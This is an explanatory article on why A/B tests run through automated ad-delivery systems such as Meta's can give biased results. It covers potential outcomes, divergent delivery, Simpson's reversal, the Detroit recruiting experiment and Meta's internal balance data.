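# Experiments run through automated delivery systems: when their results can be trusted

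## What a randomized ad experiment needs and how platforms deliver ads

Advertising platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and Google let advertisers run experiments on their own ads. These are usually A/B tests, in which the platform randomly assigns each user to one of two ads. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, describe a landscaper near Houston who designs gardens with native plants that need little water. One ad shows decorative rocks and water features and presents the gardens as beautiful, while the other presents them as a way to save water. The landscaper wants to know which message customers prefer and plans to build the whole brand around it, including offline advertising.

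But the platform doesn't show either ad to everyone assigned to it. Its software picks viewers for each ad separately, based on who seems likely to respond. The beauty ad may go mostly to people who post in craft and decor groups, and the water ad to people who comment on nature photos. If the water ad brings in more inquiries, its message may be better, or nature lovers may have been more likely to hire this landscaper whichever ad they saw.

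When can an experimenter trust the result of a test run through an automated system that selects who sees what? And what does the answer imply for AI systems that, by choosing their own actions, also choose the data people use to judge them?

### Potential outcomes and confounding

An ad's audience is the group of users an advertiser specifies as possible viewers. The landscaper's audience is high-income homeowners over 30 within 50 miles of Houston. Each homeowner either would or would not ask for a quote after seeing the beauty ad, and likewise after seeing the water ad. Statisticians call these two responses the homeowner's potential outcomes, a framework that Braun and Schwartz take from Donald Rubin's 1974 work. The effect of showing a homeowner one ad rather than the other is the difference between the two responses. Nobody can observe this difference, because each homeowner sees only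 one of the ads.

Experimenters estimate an average effect instead. Suppose the landscaper could toss a coin for each of 10,000 homeowners and ensure that each saw the ad the coin picked. Because the toss is unrelated to the homeowners' traits, the two groups will have about the same share of nature lovers, people with money to spend, and people with any other trait, including traits nobody thought to measure. The second group's behavior therefore shows roughly what the first group would have done if it had seen the other ad, and the difference between the two group averages estimates the ad's average effect.

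Confounding occurs when the groups differ in something besides the ad, and that something also affects the response. The measured difference then has two parts:

*measured difference = effect of the ad on the people who saw A + the gap that would have separated the two groups had both seen B*

Random exposure makes the second part zero on average. Without it, the second part can be any size. Suppose 2% of the people who saw the beauty ad ask for a quote, compared with 3% of those who saw the water ad, but the beauty ad's viewers would also have responded at 2% to the water ad. The two ads work equally well for those viewers, and the whole one-point gap comes from differences between the audiences. A larger test would reduce random error, but its estimate would still include those differences.

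### Balance and representativeness

A test can go wrong if its viewers lack balance or representativeness. Balance means that the people who see each version are alike on average. Representativeness means that the viewers are like the audience the experimenter wants to learn about.

Braun and Schwartz use an example with two types of user, Poets (60% of the audience) and Quants (40%), and two ads, Words and Numbers. For simplicity, we read their figures as sign-ups per thousand viewers and assume that nobody signs up without seeing an ad. Among Poets, Words brings 15 sign-ups and Numbers brings 5. Among Quants, Words brings 27 and Numbers brings 33. The first two rows below use their mixes of users. The third is a variation that uses the same sign-up rates, with equal numbers of people seeing each ad.

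| Who sees the ads | Quants among Words viewers | Quants among Numbers viewers | Sign-ups from Words | Sign-ups from Numbers | Lead of Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the audience | 40% | 40% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| One mix for both ads, with extra Quants | 57% | 57% | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| A different mix for each ad | 36% | 44% | 19 | 17 | 2 |

With extra Quants in both groups, the test is balanced but unrepresentative. The lead of 1 is a true causal effect for that group of viewers, and would mislead an experimenter only if they applied it to the whole audience. Braun and Schwartz call this arrangement proportional targeting. They don't expect platforms to offer it, because showing both ads to the same mix of viewers means each ad misses some of its best prospects.

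The bottom row has the opposite fault. Its viewers taken together are 40% Quants, exactly as in the audience, but each ad reached a different mix. The row shows Words ahead by 2, but its true lead is about 4 among the people who saw Words, about 3 among those who saw Numbers, and nearly 4 in the audience as a whole. If each ad's viewers separately matched the audience, they would also match each other, so full representativeness guarantees balance, though the two groups can be balanced without being representative.

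The landscaper could correct the bottom row by reweighting if she knew which users were Poets. But the platform keeps its user profiles proprietary and reports only total responses for large groups.

### How an ad reaches a screen

Much of the public information about ad delivery concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta published some of it after a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads.

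An advertiser first chooses a business objective, such as website visits or app downloads, then an audience and the content of the ad, according to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023). It also sets a budget and a bid. Meta's *Bidding overview*, developer documentation updated in June 2026, says the system uses the advertiser's optimization goal to decide which people get the ad, so an advertiser who optimizes for app installs reaches people who are more likely to install the app. The meaning of the bid also depends on the goal. A ten-dollar bid can be for a thousand daily unique views or for a single install. Many advertisers set a budget instead of bidding on particular people, and the platform bids on their behalf without reporting the individual bids (Imana, Shen and colleagues, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025).

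Next, a user scrolls toward a spot where an ad will appear. The system gathers the ads whose audience includes this user, narrows them down in several ranking stages, and holds an auction among those that remain. Each auction is for one impression, a single showing of one ad to one user. The ad with the highest total value wins. Meta's own account gives the calculation in words: bid multiplied by estimated action rate, with ad quality taken into account. Imana and colleagues write it as an equation:

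*total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score*

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants. The quality score is also a prediction, based on things such as how often people hide the ad and whether its language is sensational. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, gives a shorter formula, advertiser bid plus quality bid, in which the advertiser bid is the money value of the impression to the advertiser. The two versions agree if the advertiser bid in the shorter one already includes the action rate. Imana and colleagues add that Meta's machine learning controls every term, including the bid, and that advertisers can't see any of them.

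Suppose the landscaper bids $40 for an inquiry, and ignore ad quality. If the platform predicts a 1% chance that a decor enthusiast will inquire, the beauty ad is worth 40 cents in that auction ($40 × 1%). If it predicts a 0.1% chance for a neighbor, the ad is worth 4 cents. Against a rival ad worth 20 cents in both auctions, the landscaper wins the first and loses the second with the same bid. Instagram explains on a help page for people who see its ads that the highest bidder doesn't always win. Google's auctions also depend on more than money, and its *About the Display Network ad auction* lists campaign targets, budget and a quality score as the basis for ranking.

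Braun and Schwartz use the industry term "relevance" for a platform's prediction of how a particular user will respond to a particular ad and how good the ad is. In the system that Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes, one model processes thousands of a user's past events, such as clicks, views and purchases, and stores a numerical summary. A second, faster model combines that summary with fresh signals and information about the ad, then scores the match between user and ad while the user scrolls. Meta credits this and related improvements with 6% more conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook, which helps explain why a platform would be reluctant to turn relevance off for an experiment.

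The user then clicks, buys, hides the ad or scrolls past, and the platform uses these reactions as data. The family of models behind Meta's ads learns from ad content and from how people interact with both ads and ordinary posts (Meta, 2025). Instagram tells users that its predictions for an ad improve as more people view it, give feedback on it or buy through it. Delivery can therefore shift while a test is running.

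So even with no experiment under way, an ad's viewers are not a fair sample of its audience. For housing ads, the gap was wide enough that Meta agreed in a settlement to build a correction. Timmaraju and colleagues describe a system that compares the demographic mix of an ad's impressions with the mix of all ad impressions the same audience receives, then adjusts bids to bring the two closer. If men and women in the audience each receive half of all impressions, but women receive 60% of this ad's, the discrepancy is 10%. Imana and colleagues report that the settlement requires Meta to keep the gender discrepancy below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions. The system corrects only for gender and estimated race, and only in ads about housing, jobs and credit. It would not adjust a landscaper's ad, and it does not correct for traits such as an interest in nature photos.

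### How a test tool assigns users

Random assignment in an A/B test happens outside the auction. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's procedure, which they call broadly standard in the industry.

1. When an advertiser creates a test, the system generates a random 64-bit number for it, known as a salt.
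2. The system joins this number to each user's identifier.
3. It puts the result through a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any input into a number that looks random. Meta uses one called Murmur.
4. It divides that number by a large prime and keeps the remainder, which places the user in one of many small buckets.
5. It hands out the buckets to the versions in the proportions the advertiser asked for. An advertiser who wants 20% of users in one group gets 20% of the buckets.

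The same user and salt always produce the same bucket, so a person who returns on a later day stays in the same group. Each new test uses a new salt, which reshuffles everyone, so a user's group in one advertiser's test does not predict their group in another's. The calculation does not depend on age, tastes or past purchases.

Meta uses this procedure for both A/B tests and lift tests. A lift test measures an ad's effect by randomly withholding it from some users who could have seen it. The procedure is a sound method of random assignment. In an A/B test, it produces two large groups of users who are alike on average.

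### Eligibility and exposure

The hash determines eligibility, meaning which ad the test has assigned to a user. Exposure, meaning whether the user is shown that ad, still depends on the auction. Burtch and colleagues explain that if the beauty ad would have won an auction for someone in the water group, the system withholds it and shows the next best ad. For someone in the beauty group, the auction runs as usual, and the bid, predicted response and quality score determine whether the beauty ad appears.

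The two-outcome picture is too simple here, so Braun and Schwartz give each user four potential outcomes, one for each combination of assigned ad and whether the user sees it. The two outcomes for unseen ads are the same, because an ad can't affect someone who doesn't see it. That leaves three distinct outcomes, one for seeing the first ad, one for seeing the second, and one for seeing neither. Each user is assigned an ad at random, but the platform decides who sees it mainly by predicting how users will respond.

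The two research teams agree on these facts, though they differ somewhat over wording. Braun and Schwartz warn experimenters not to expect users to be randomly assigned to ad treatments. Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta full-time or part-time, object that users' eligibility for an ad is randomly assigned, but concede that who receives the ad is not random. They regard this nonrandom delivery as what the tool is meant to do. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of content have to treat it as a hazard, as *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) does in a field experiment on the comments that appear with social media ads.

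The distinction matters more because Meta's A/B test counts only outcomes that it can link to an exposure, rather than the responses of everyone eligible. Random assignment ensures that the homeowners eligible for the beauty ad resemble, on average, those eligible for the water ad. But the inquiries in the landscaper's report come from the smaller groups who see the ads, and random assignment doesn't ensure that those groups are alike.

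## How random assignment ends in unequal audiences

Braun and Schwartz built a small mathematical model of the step between eligibility and exposure. They use it to show how two randomly assigned groups become different sets of viewers, and how far this can distort a test's result. Poets and Quants, and the ads Words and Numbers, come from this model.

### From targeting probabilities to viewer mixes

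Each user in the model has a type, which the platform's algorithm can act on but the experimenter can't see. The two types used here, Poets and Quants, stand in for much finer categories, such as the paper's example of men who get political memes from friends, post to Instagram at least weekly and will probably buy gardening supplies next month. The formulas work for any number of types, but using two keeps the arithmetic short.

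Once the platform has randomly assigned a user to an ad, the algorithm shows it to them with a probability that depends on both the user's type and the ad. Braun and Schwartz call this the targeting probability. The description works even if the algorithm's rules are deterministic, because someone who can't see those rules can still ask what fraction of the eligible Poets saw the Words ad.

Suppose the audience has 200,000 users, 60% of them Poets, and the platform splits them evenly between the ads. Each ad reaches one in five of the users eligible for it. The targeting probabilities below reproduce the viewer mixes in Braun and Schwartz's main example.

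| | Eligible Poets | Eligible Quants | Poets' chance of seeing the ad | Quants' chance of seeing the ad | Poets who see it | Quants who see it | Quants among viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 60,000 | 40,000 | 19.3% | 21% | 11,600 | 8,400 | 42% |
| Numbers | 60,000 | 40,000 | 8.7% | 37% | 5,200 | 14,800 | 74% |

Random assignment has worked, since the two eligible groups are identical. The viewers differ because the algorithm showed Numbers to 37% of its eligible Quants and to fewer than 9% of its eligible Poets. The last column follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new information. Here the information is that the ad reached the user:

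*Quants' share of an ad's viewers = Quants' share of the audience × (Quants' chance of seeing the ad ÷ the average user's chance of seeing it)*

For Numbers this gives 40% × (37% ÷ 20%) = 74%. For Words it gives 40% × (21% ÷ 20%) = 42%.

Braun and Schwartz define divergent delivery as an odds ratio:

*odds ratio = odds that a Words viewer is a Poet ÷ odds that a Numbers viewer is a Poet*

The odds of Poets to Quants are 58 to 42, or 1.38, for Words and 26 to 74, or 0.35, for Numbers, so the odds ratio is about 3.9. A ratio of 1 means the two audiences have the same mix. A ratio above 1 means delivery favors Poets for Words and Quants for Numbers, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

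Dividing the ratio of targeting probabilities for Words (19.3% ÷ 21%) by the ratio for Numbers (8.7% ÷ 37%) gives the same odds ratio. The audience's mix cancels out, as do differences in how many people each ad reaches and in how often the types log in, as long as the login difference is the same for both ads. *The A/B Test Deception* (Braun and Schwartz, 2021), an earlier draft of the paper, treats logging in as a separate filter that a user must pass before seeing any ad. If Quants spend twice as much time on the platform as Poets, both ads will reach extra Quants. An odds ratio of 1 therefore guarantees that the two ads reach the same mix of types, but not that the mix is representative.

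### How the result changes sign

The results depend on the mix of users who see each ad and on how each type responds to it. Braun and Schwartz measure that response as lift, the increase in a user's chance of signing up from seeing the ad. A lift of 0.15 means 150 extra sign-ups per thousand viewers. For Poets, the lift is 0.15 from Words and 0.05 from Numbers. For Quants, it is 0.27 from Words and 0.33 from Numbers. The sign-up table in the previous section used these figures divided by ten. Real ads rarely produce lifts close to either set of figures, according to the 2021 draft, but shrinking every lift by the same factor doesn't change which ad wins or the relative size of the error.

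An ad's overall lift is the average of its lifts for the two types, weighted by their shares of its viewers. If both ads reached a random sample of the audience, Words would score 0.198 and Numbers 0.162, a lead of 0.036 for Words. With the mixes from the table, the calculation becomes:

*Words: (58% × 0.15) + (42% × 0.27) = 0.200*

*Numbers: (26% × 0.05) + (74% × 0.33) = 0.257*

Numbers now appears to lead by 0.057. (Braun and Schwartz print its lift as 0.25, presumably because they worked from unrounded inputs.)

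The result moves by 0.093, from 0.036 in favor of Words to 0.057 against it. Braun and Schwartz split this error into two parts using the balanced case from the previous section's table, in which Quants make up 57% of each ad's viewers. That is close to their share of all viewers in the test, so the balanced case keeps the algorithm's general preference for Quants and removes only the difference between the ads. In that case, Words would lead by 0.009.

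- Loss of representativeness takes the lead of Words from 0.036 to 0.009, a change of 0.027.
- Loss of balance takes it from 0.009 to −0.057, a change of 0.066.

So about 70% of the error in this example comes from imbalance, and imbalance alone changes the winner.

The 2021 draft also has a formula for the error in each ad's lift, which locates the problem more exactly:

*error = (Quants' share of the ad's viewers − Quants' share of the audience) × (Quants' lift − Poets' lift)*

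For Words the error is 0.02 × 0.12, or about 0.002. For Numbers it is 0.34 × 0.28, or about 0.095. Words reached viewers who matched the audience very closely, and the test measured its lift very accurately. The comparison between the two ads still failed because skewed delivery of one ad is enough to bias it.

The reported lead of 0.057 is wrong even for the people who took part. An appendix to the published paper defines the true difference between the ads separately for each ad's viewers. Words is better by 0.033 among the people who saw Words, and Numbers is better by 0.018 among those who saw Numbers. The effect of switching ads is therefore not 0.057 for either group, or for any mixture of the two.

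These figures also understate the error in an ordinary A/B test. Lift subtracts the sign-ups that would have happened without the ad, but measuring it requires a holdout group for each ad. Without holdouts, any difference in how often Poets and Quants sign up unprompted also affects the comparison. If 2% of Poets and 4% of Quants would sign up anyway, the Numbers ad would gain another 0.006 over the Words ad just because more of its viewers are Quants.

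### Simpson's reversal

In Braun and Schwartz's first example, the test's winner, Numbers, is at least the better ad for Quants. In their second, Numbers wins even though it is worse for every user. Words adds 0.12 for Poets and 0.31 for Quants, while Numbers adds 0.08 and 0.29, so Words would lead by 0.032 in a random sample of the audience. But Quants make up 42% of the users shown Words and 74% of those shown Numbers, so Words averages 0.200 in the test and Numbers 0.235.

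This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each of several groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) traces it to a confounding variable that strongly influences both of the quantities under study. Here that variable is user type, which affects both which ad users see and how they respond. People who build ad systems have long known the paradox, and *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) includes a classic example in its treatment of ad placement. The paradox is less familiar in randomized tests, since randomization is the usual protection against it.

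*Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025) describes a milder case from a real experiment that compared a new algorithm for recommending ads in a feed with an older one. People from a segment with a low conversion rate were more likely to end up in the new algorithm's group. Overall, the two groups converted at similar rates, and a standard test found no significant difference (p = 0.154), but within segments the new algorithm did better. The analysts found this by splitting the results by segment, which an advertiser who gets only totals from a platform can't do.

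The 2021 draft gives the exact condition for a reversal. With Words as the better ad for both types, Numbers will appear to win when:

*(Quants' lift from Numbers − Poets' lift from Numbers) × (Quants' share of Numbers viewers − Quants' share of Words viewers) > average advantage of Words among its own viewers*

In the example, the left side is 0.21 × 0.32, or 0.067. The right side is the average of an advantage of 0.04 for Poets and 0.02 for Quants, weighted 58 to 42, or 0.032. The difference, 0.036 when calculated from the unrounded values, is exactly the false lead of Numbers.

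For a reversal to occur, therefore, the better ad must be only slightly better within each type, and the types must respond very differently to the weaker ad. The more responsive type must also make up a larger share of the weaker ad's viewers than of the better ad's.

The first two conditions are easy to believe. Advertisers often test variations on one theme, so the ads' effects will be close together, while people differ widely in their interest in the product. The third doesn't require very uneven delivery. If 42% of Words viewers are Quants, Numbers overtakes Words once more than 57% of its own viewers are Quants, an odds ratio of about 1.8.

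The advertiser can't tell when this has happened. The report would show 0.200 against 0.257 in the first example and 0.200 against 0.235 in the second, and the advertiser couldn't determine from either pair whether Numbers is better for Quants or for nobody. Even a single lift of 0.200 is ambiguous, because it fits the Words viewers described above but would equally fit an even split of Poets and Quants with lifts of 0.10 and 0.30.

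### Why testing can make reversals likelier

Braun and Schwartz argue that running an experiment can encourage a reversal. In an ordinary campaign, an algorithm that found Words ahead among both types could stop delivering Numbers. A test comparing the two ads has to show Numbers to somebody, and the algorithm gets the most sign-ups from it by showing it to Quants, whose lift from it is 0.29, compared with 0.08 for Poets. Quants who see the weaker ad still respond more than Poets who see the stronger one, at 0.29 compared with 0.12.

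This explains why Numbers would go to Quants, but not why Words would go to anyone else. Quants are also the better prospects for Words, by 0.31 to 0.12. An algorithm that maximized sign-ups from each ad separately would favor Quants for both, and the two audience mixes would become similar again. For the mixes to differ, something else has to keep Words away from Quants.

Braun and Schwartz say that an algorithm may overreact to the ads' content. It might send Words almost entirely to Poets because of how the ad looks, even when the actual difference in response is slight. This happens in their second example, where Quants respond 2.6 times as strongly as Poets to Words and 3.6 times as strongly to Numbers. The second ratio is 1.4 times the first, but the odds ratio for delivery is 3.9. Competition could have a similar effect if rival advertisers outbid Words for Quants more often than they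 outbid Numbers.

The model proves that reversals are possible and shows what would cause them, but not how common they are. Braun and Schwartz offer no estimate, which would require the lift for each type, and platforms don't report that. A complete reversal, in which the losing ad is better for every type, is also harder to get as the number of types grows, because a single type that prefers the other ad is enough to prevent it, a limit acknowledged in the 2021 draft. But the first example shows that an experimenter can pick the wrong ad for the audience as a whole without a Simpson's reversal, and the problem is the same even if a few types prefer that ad.

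### When divergent delivery does harm

Braun and Schwartz simulated 800 combinations of user responses and delivery patterns to see how the error behaves beyond two examples. For each combination, they generated 15 audiences of 200,000 users. Poets made up 60% of users according to the main text, but half according to the appendix. In the main results, Words was 15% more effective than Numbers overall. The odds ratio ranged from 1/8 to 8, and the algorithm's overall preference ranged from five Quants per Poet to five Poets per Quant. Because they had generated every user's response to both ads, they could compare the test's result with the true one.

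| Overall response of the two types | Do the types favor different ads? | What divergent delivery does to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | No | Nothing |
| Equal | Yes | Nothing, though an overall tilt toward one type still shifts the result |
| Quants respond three times as much | No | Favors whichever ad gets more of the Quants, and can cause a Simpson's reversal |
| Quants respond three times as much | Yes | Favors whichever ad gets more of the Quants, by an amount that depends on each type's response to each ad |

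In the second row, Poets prefer Words, Quants prefer Numbers, and the algorithm sends each ad to the type that prefers it, yet the comparison surprisingly comes out the same as it would with balanced viewers. To see why, suppose Words has a lift of 0.25 for Poets and 0.17 for Quants, while Numbers has a lift of 0.15 for Poets and 0.23 for Quants. Each type's average lift across the two ads is 0.20. In an audience split evenly between the types, Words scores 0.21 and Numbers 0.19. If Quants instead make up 25% of Words viewers and 75% of Numbers viewers, Words scores 0.23 and Numbers 0.21. Both scores are too high by 0.02, so the lead of Words is still 0.02.

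The errors cancel because each ad gains equally from being shown to the users who like it. They stop canceling when one type of user is more responsive whichever ad they see, because the ad shown to more of that type gains more. Matching people to the ads they prefer can be harmless by itself. Differences in general responsiveness are the main source of distortion, and a platform looks for them when it predicts who will buy.

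The 2021 draft simulated three ads and an audience split evenly between the two types. For a given odds ratio, divergent delivery added the most error when the types differed most in responsiveness and the algorithm picked both types equally often overall. The pooled viewers of all the ads then have the same mix of types as the audience, so an experimenter who compared only those two groups would find nothing wrong in the tests with the worst imbalance. When nearly every viewer is a Quant, the mix of types can differ little from one ad to another.

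In the simulations, the platform's interests also conflicted with the experimenter's. Divergent delivery added the most conversions when it sent each ad to the type of user that preferred it. An algorithm that mismatched ads and users would lose conversions. According to the draft, better matching earns more money but also adds to the error in the comparison.

### Why reweighting by age and gender can't repair the result

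The standard remedy for unequal groups is to compare the ads within each subgroup, then average the differences, weighting each by the subgroup's share of the audience. This would fully correct the first example if the analyst could see each person's type. Words leads by 0.10 among Poets and trails by 0.06 among Quants, so its weighted average lead is (60% × 0.10) − (40% × 0.06) = 0.036, which is the true lead.

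Platforms report results by age and gender, but reweighting by those may not correct an imbalance between Poets and Quants, because both types exist among men and women of every age. Suppose that half the audience are women, that 60% of each gender are Poets, and that the algorithm selects viewers only by type. Each ad's viewers will then be exactly half women, but within each gender, 42% of Words viewers and 74% of Numbers viewers will be Quants. Numbers will therefore appear to lead by 0.057 within each gender, and reweighting by gender will leave that lead unchanged, since any weighted average of the two is also 0.057.

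Reweighting would work if gender were the only trait that affected delivery. Braun and Schwartz observed a gender imbalance in their own experiment on recruitment ads for the City of Detroit, but they argue that delivery depends more on proprietary information than on broad demographics.

Meta's internal data shows that the ads in an A/B test can reach different kinds of people. Burtch and colleagues compared the people who saw each ad in 181,890 tests using standardized mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation. For ordinary traits such as age, gender, language and phone operating system, 13.67% of the differences exceeded 0.20, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. The share rose to 24.03% for Meta's user embedding, a list of 72 numbers that summarizes a user's behavior and that Meta uses to rank ads. Many of these tests also varied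 the budget or the audience between ads, which inflates both figures, but the groups were clearly less balanced on the embedding than on the ordinary traits. Burtch and colleagues recommend that advertisers check age and gender, but warn that balance on those traits doesn't guarantee balance on others.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether a much richer set of traits would be enough, using 663 large Facebook experiments that had measured each campaign's effect compared with no campaign. The researchers set the randomization aside and tried to recover the same effects by statistical adjustment, using more than 5,000 features of each user. For the outcomes closest to a purchase, the median lift in the experiments was 5%, but a machine-learning method put it at 24%, and a method that matches users with similar chances of exposure put it at 64%.

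That study compared an ad with no ad, a different problem from comparing two ads and one where the errors may well be larger. In both cases, though, the adjustment has to undo the algorithm's selection of viewers. It failed in that study even with thousands of features, and an advertiser has only a few coarse ones.

More detailed reports from the platform would help. The 2021 draft suggests them but notes that they would reduce users' privacy. The published paper adds that a platform may not save the criteria its algorithm used. Even a full list of user types would not always be enough. If the algorithm showed Words only to Poets and Numbers only to Quants, reweighting could not supply the Quants' responses to Words or the Poets' responses to Numbers.

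## How unequal the audiences are in practice, and how far test settings reduce it

Researchers first measured unequal delivery by running ordinary ads and recording who received them. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook campaigns. In their main comparisons, the ads had the same budget, schedule and targeting settings, and differed only in content. A bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men on average, and a cosmetics ad's was over 90% women. The picture caused most of the gap. When the researchers reduced both ads to a bare link, men made up 48% of the bodybuilding ad's viewers and 40% of the cosmetics ad's. Restoring the text and headline changed little, but restoring the picture brought back the full gap.

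Facebook's software might have predicted from the picture who would be interested, or it might have tracked who clicked in the first few minutes and shown the ad to similar people. To find out which, the researchers ran the two ads for six and a half hours and then swapped their pictures. Within an hour the mix of men and women seeing each ad had reversed, although neither group's click rate had changed.

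They also made ten pictures 98% transparent, five of them stereotypically masculine and five feminine. People saw a blank white square, but the files still held the image data. The transparent pictures went to the same mix of men and women as the ordinary ones. When the ads could go to any adult in the United States, masculine pictures reached audiences that were 58% men, compared with 44% for feminine pictures. With smaller audiences built from random phone numbers, the figures were 43% and 39%. Viewers couldn't respond to pictures they couldn't see, so the software must have been sorting the ads by their image data. The landscaper therefore can't avoid divergent delivery by stopping a test early, before the system has learned from clicks.

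The transparent ads appear to have used Facebook's Reach objective, which aims to show an ad to as many people as possible. With the Traffic objective, Facebook adjusted the contrast, which made the hidden pictures visible. Researchers at Meta now recommend the Reach objective for reducing imbalance.

Realistic job ads had skewed audiences too. With identical targeting and budgets, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% men and over 70% white, while ads for janitor jobs reached one that was over 65% women and over 75% Black.

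### The price of reaching women

For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran one Facebook ad for careers in science and engineering in 191 countries, targeted at both men and women. It received about 2.5 million impressions among men and 2.0 million among women. A preference for likely clickers could not explain this skew, because women who saw the ad clicked more often than men did, at 0.167% compared with 0.131%.

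Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the gap to competition from other advertisers. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more to reach women, on an average suggested bid of 45 cents, so an advertiser with one maximum bid for everyone would lose more of the auctions for women. But the advertiser in their study paid practically the same price per click for both sexes, about 12 cents, which fits this explanation only if it lost the expensive auctions. Lambrecht and Tucker had no randomized comparison and call their account suggestive. Ali and colleagues tested the idea by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones.

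In an A/B test, two ads with the same budget and bid face the same competition, so the cost of reaching women should make both audiences less representative without making them much different from each other. But different pictures can make the audiences differ, and so can different budgets, even if the ads are identical.

Both studies describe Facebook before Meta built its correction for housing, job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues audited that correction in 2025 with a method based on the earlier paired ads. *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses how to reduce skew when demographic data are missing. This work is meant to prevent discrimination and provides little information about what happens inside a platform's own testing tool.

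### The Detroit recruiting experiment

Braun and Schwartz became interested in divergent delivery after one of their own tests went wrong. In the summer of 2018, they were helping the City of Detroit recruit employees, and the city wanted to know which messages would attract people its usual methods didn't reach. It planned to use the answer in posters and flyers as well as online, much as the landscaper would.

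The experiment used Facebook's tool for an A/B test with holdouts. The audience was everyone aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of Detroit City Hall, excluding Canada. Twelve ads covered every combination of three careers, two headlines (serve your community or advance your career) and two styles of text (rational or emotional). Two more ads, for local nonprofits, served as controls. Over three weeks the 14 ads reached 96,150 people, of whom 50.2% were women.

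| Ads | Women among the people reached |
|---|---|
| Domestic violence officer | 52.2% |
| Data analyst | 49.7% |
| Patrol officer | 47.4% |
| Emotional text | 50.3% |
| Rational text | 49.2% |
| "Serve your community" headline | 50.1% |
| "Advance your career" headline | 49.4% |
| Control: school attendance campaign | 57.0% |
| Control: police athletic league | 50.8% |

The career and control gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for both), while the headline gap is borderline (p = 0.046). The experiment shows that a formal test can deliver its ads to different mixes of people even when Facebook randomly assigns people to ads.

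The gaps are modest. The share of women differs by 4.8 percentage points, or about 0.10 standard deviations, between the domestic violence and patrol ads, and even the widest gap in the table, 57.0% against 47.4%, is 0.19 standard deviations. Suppose 2% of women and 1% of men would fill in the city's form whichever ad they saw. A 4.8-point difference in the share of women would then create a false difference of about 0.05 percentage points between two equally good ads. That is roughly 3% of the average response, so a gender imbalance alone would rarely make the worse ad look better.

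Braun and Schwartz expect the traits Facebook didn't report to be unbalanced too, but the Detroit data can't confirm this. The data also can't show whether the skew changed which message appeared to work best.

### What Meta's records show

Burtch and colleagues could look at the hidden traits because most of them work for Meta, which holds the data. Three of the five are regular Meta employees who own its stock. Burtch is a university professor who also works for Meta eight hours a week, and Brett Gordon, of Northwestern University, has a part-time role at Amazon. Outsiders can't easily check the results because they don't have the same access.

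They compared groups on 86 user features, made up of 14 ordinary traits and the 72 dimensions of Meta's user embedding. For each feature they calculated a standardized mean difference and a p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups differ only by luck. In that case, about 5% of p-values would fall below 0.05.

| | Lift tests | A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
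| Number of tests | 3,204 | 181,890 |
| p-values at or below 0.05 | 5% | 25% |
| Standardized differences above 0.2 | 0.16% | 22% |

The lift tests, which compare everyone assigned to an ad with everyone assigned to a holdout group, are consistent with random assignment. But in the A/B tests, a quarter of the p-values fall below 0.05, five times the share expected by chance.

Some of the difference between 0.16% and 22% must be noise, because small groups differ more by chance. The lift tests averaged about 4.8 million observations each and the A/B tests about 150,000. Burtch and colleagues also worked from a 10% sample of the A/B impressions and kept any test with at least 30 sampled impressions per ad. With only 30 per ad, chance alone would push about 44% of standardized differences past 0.2. The p-values are therefore better evidence that the imbalance is systematic.

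The A/B analysis counts impressions rather than people, so someone who saw an ad four times can count four times. This can make a difference due to chance look statistically significant. Burtch and colleagues think the imbalance is too strong for this to matter much.

The 0.2 threshold is also generous enough that every gender gap in the Detroit table would fall below it. Burtch and colleagues note that the threshold comes from a very different field and may not suit advertising, and that some statisticians prefer 0.1.

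### Matching the settings

Many of the A/B tests varied more than the ad's content, so Burtch and colleagues kept only those in which both ads had the same optimization goal, audience, budget and bid. That left 46,912 tests.

| Shared goal | Tests with the same goal | Differences above 0.2 | Tests that also matched audience, budget and bid | Differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 8,935 | 12.1% | 612 | 5.1% |
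| Conversions | 48,265 | 16.8% | 8,173 | 14.4% |
| Leads | 14,395 | 21.9% | 1,227 | 22.9% |
| Engagement | 59,324 | 24.5% | 20,865 | 27.6% |
| Traffic | 48,169 | 26.3% | 16,035 | 28.8% |

When Burtch and colleagues filtered for tests with matched settings, the share of large differences fell for awareness tests but rose for leads, engagement and traffic, although they say the filters reduce imbalance considerably. With each test weighted equally, the share was about 25% across all matched tests, slightly higher than the 22% across all A/B tests. The matched tests may have been smaller or may have compared more distinctive ads, so this doesn't show that matching settings increases imbalance. But these results give an advertiser who matches every setting and still optimizes for clicks no reason to expect balanced audiences.

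The campaign's goal matters more. An awareness campaign tells the system to reach many different people, while a conversion campaign tells it to find likely buyers. In the matched samples, 18% of p-values were below 0.05 for awareness and 32% for conversions, even though the awareness tests were about five times larger and so better able to detect small gaps. The paper's explanation is that the algorithm is more selective when the goal is closer to a purchase. But traffic and engagement campaigns have about twice the share of large differences that conversion campaigns have, although their goals are further from a purchase. The data support the simpler conclusion that audiences are less unequal in awareness campaigns than in the others.

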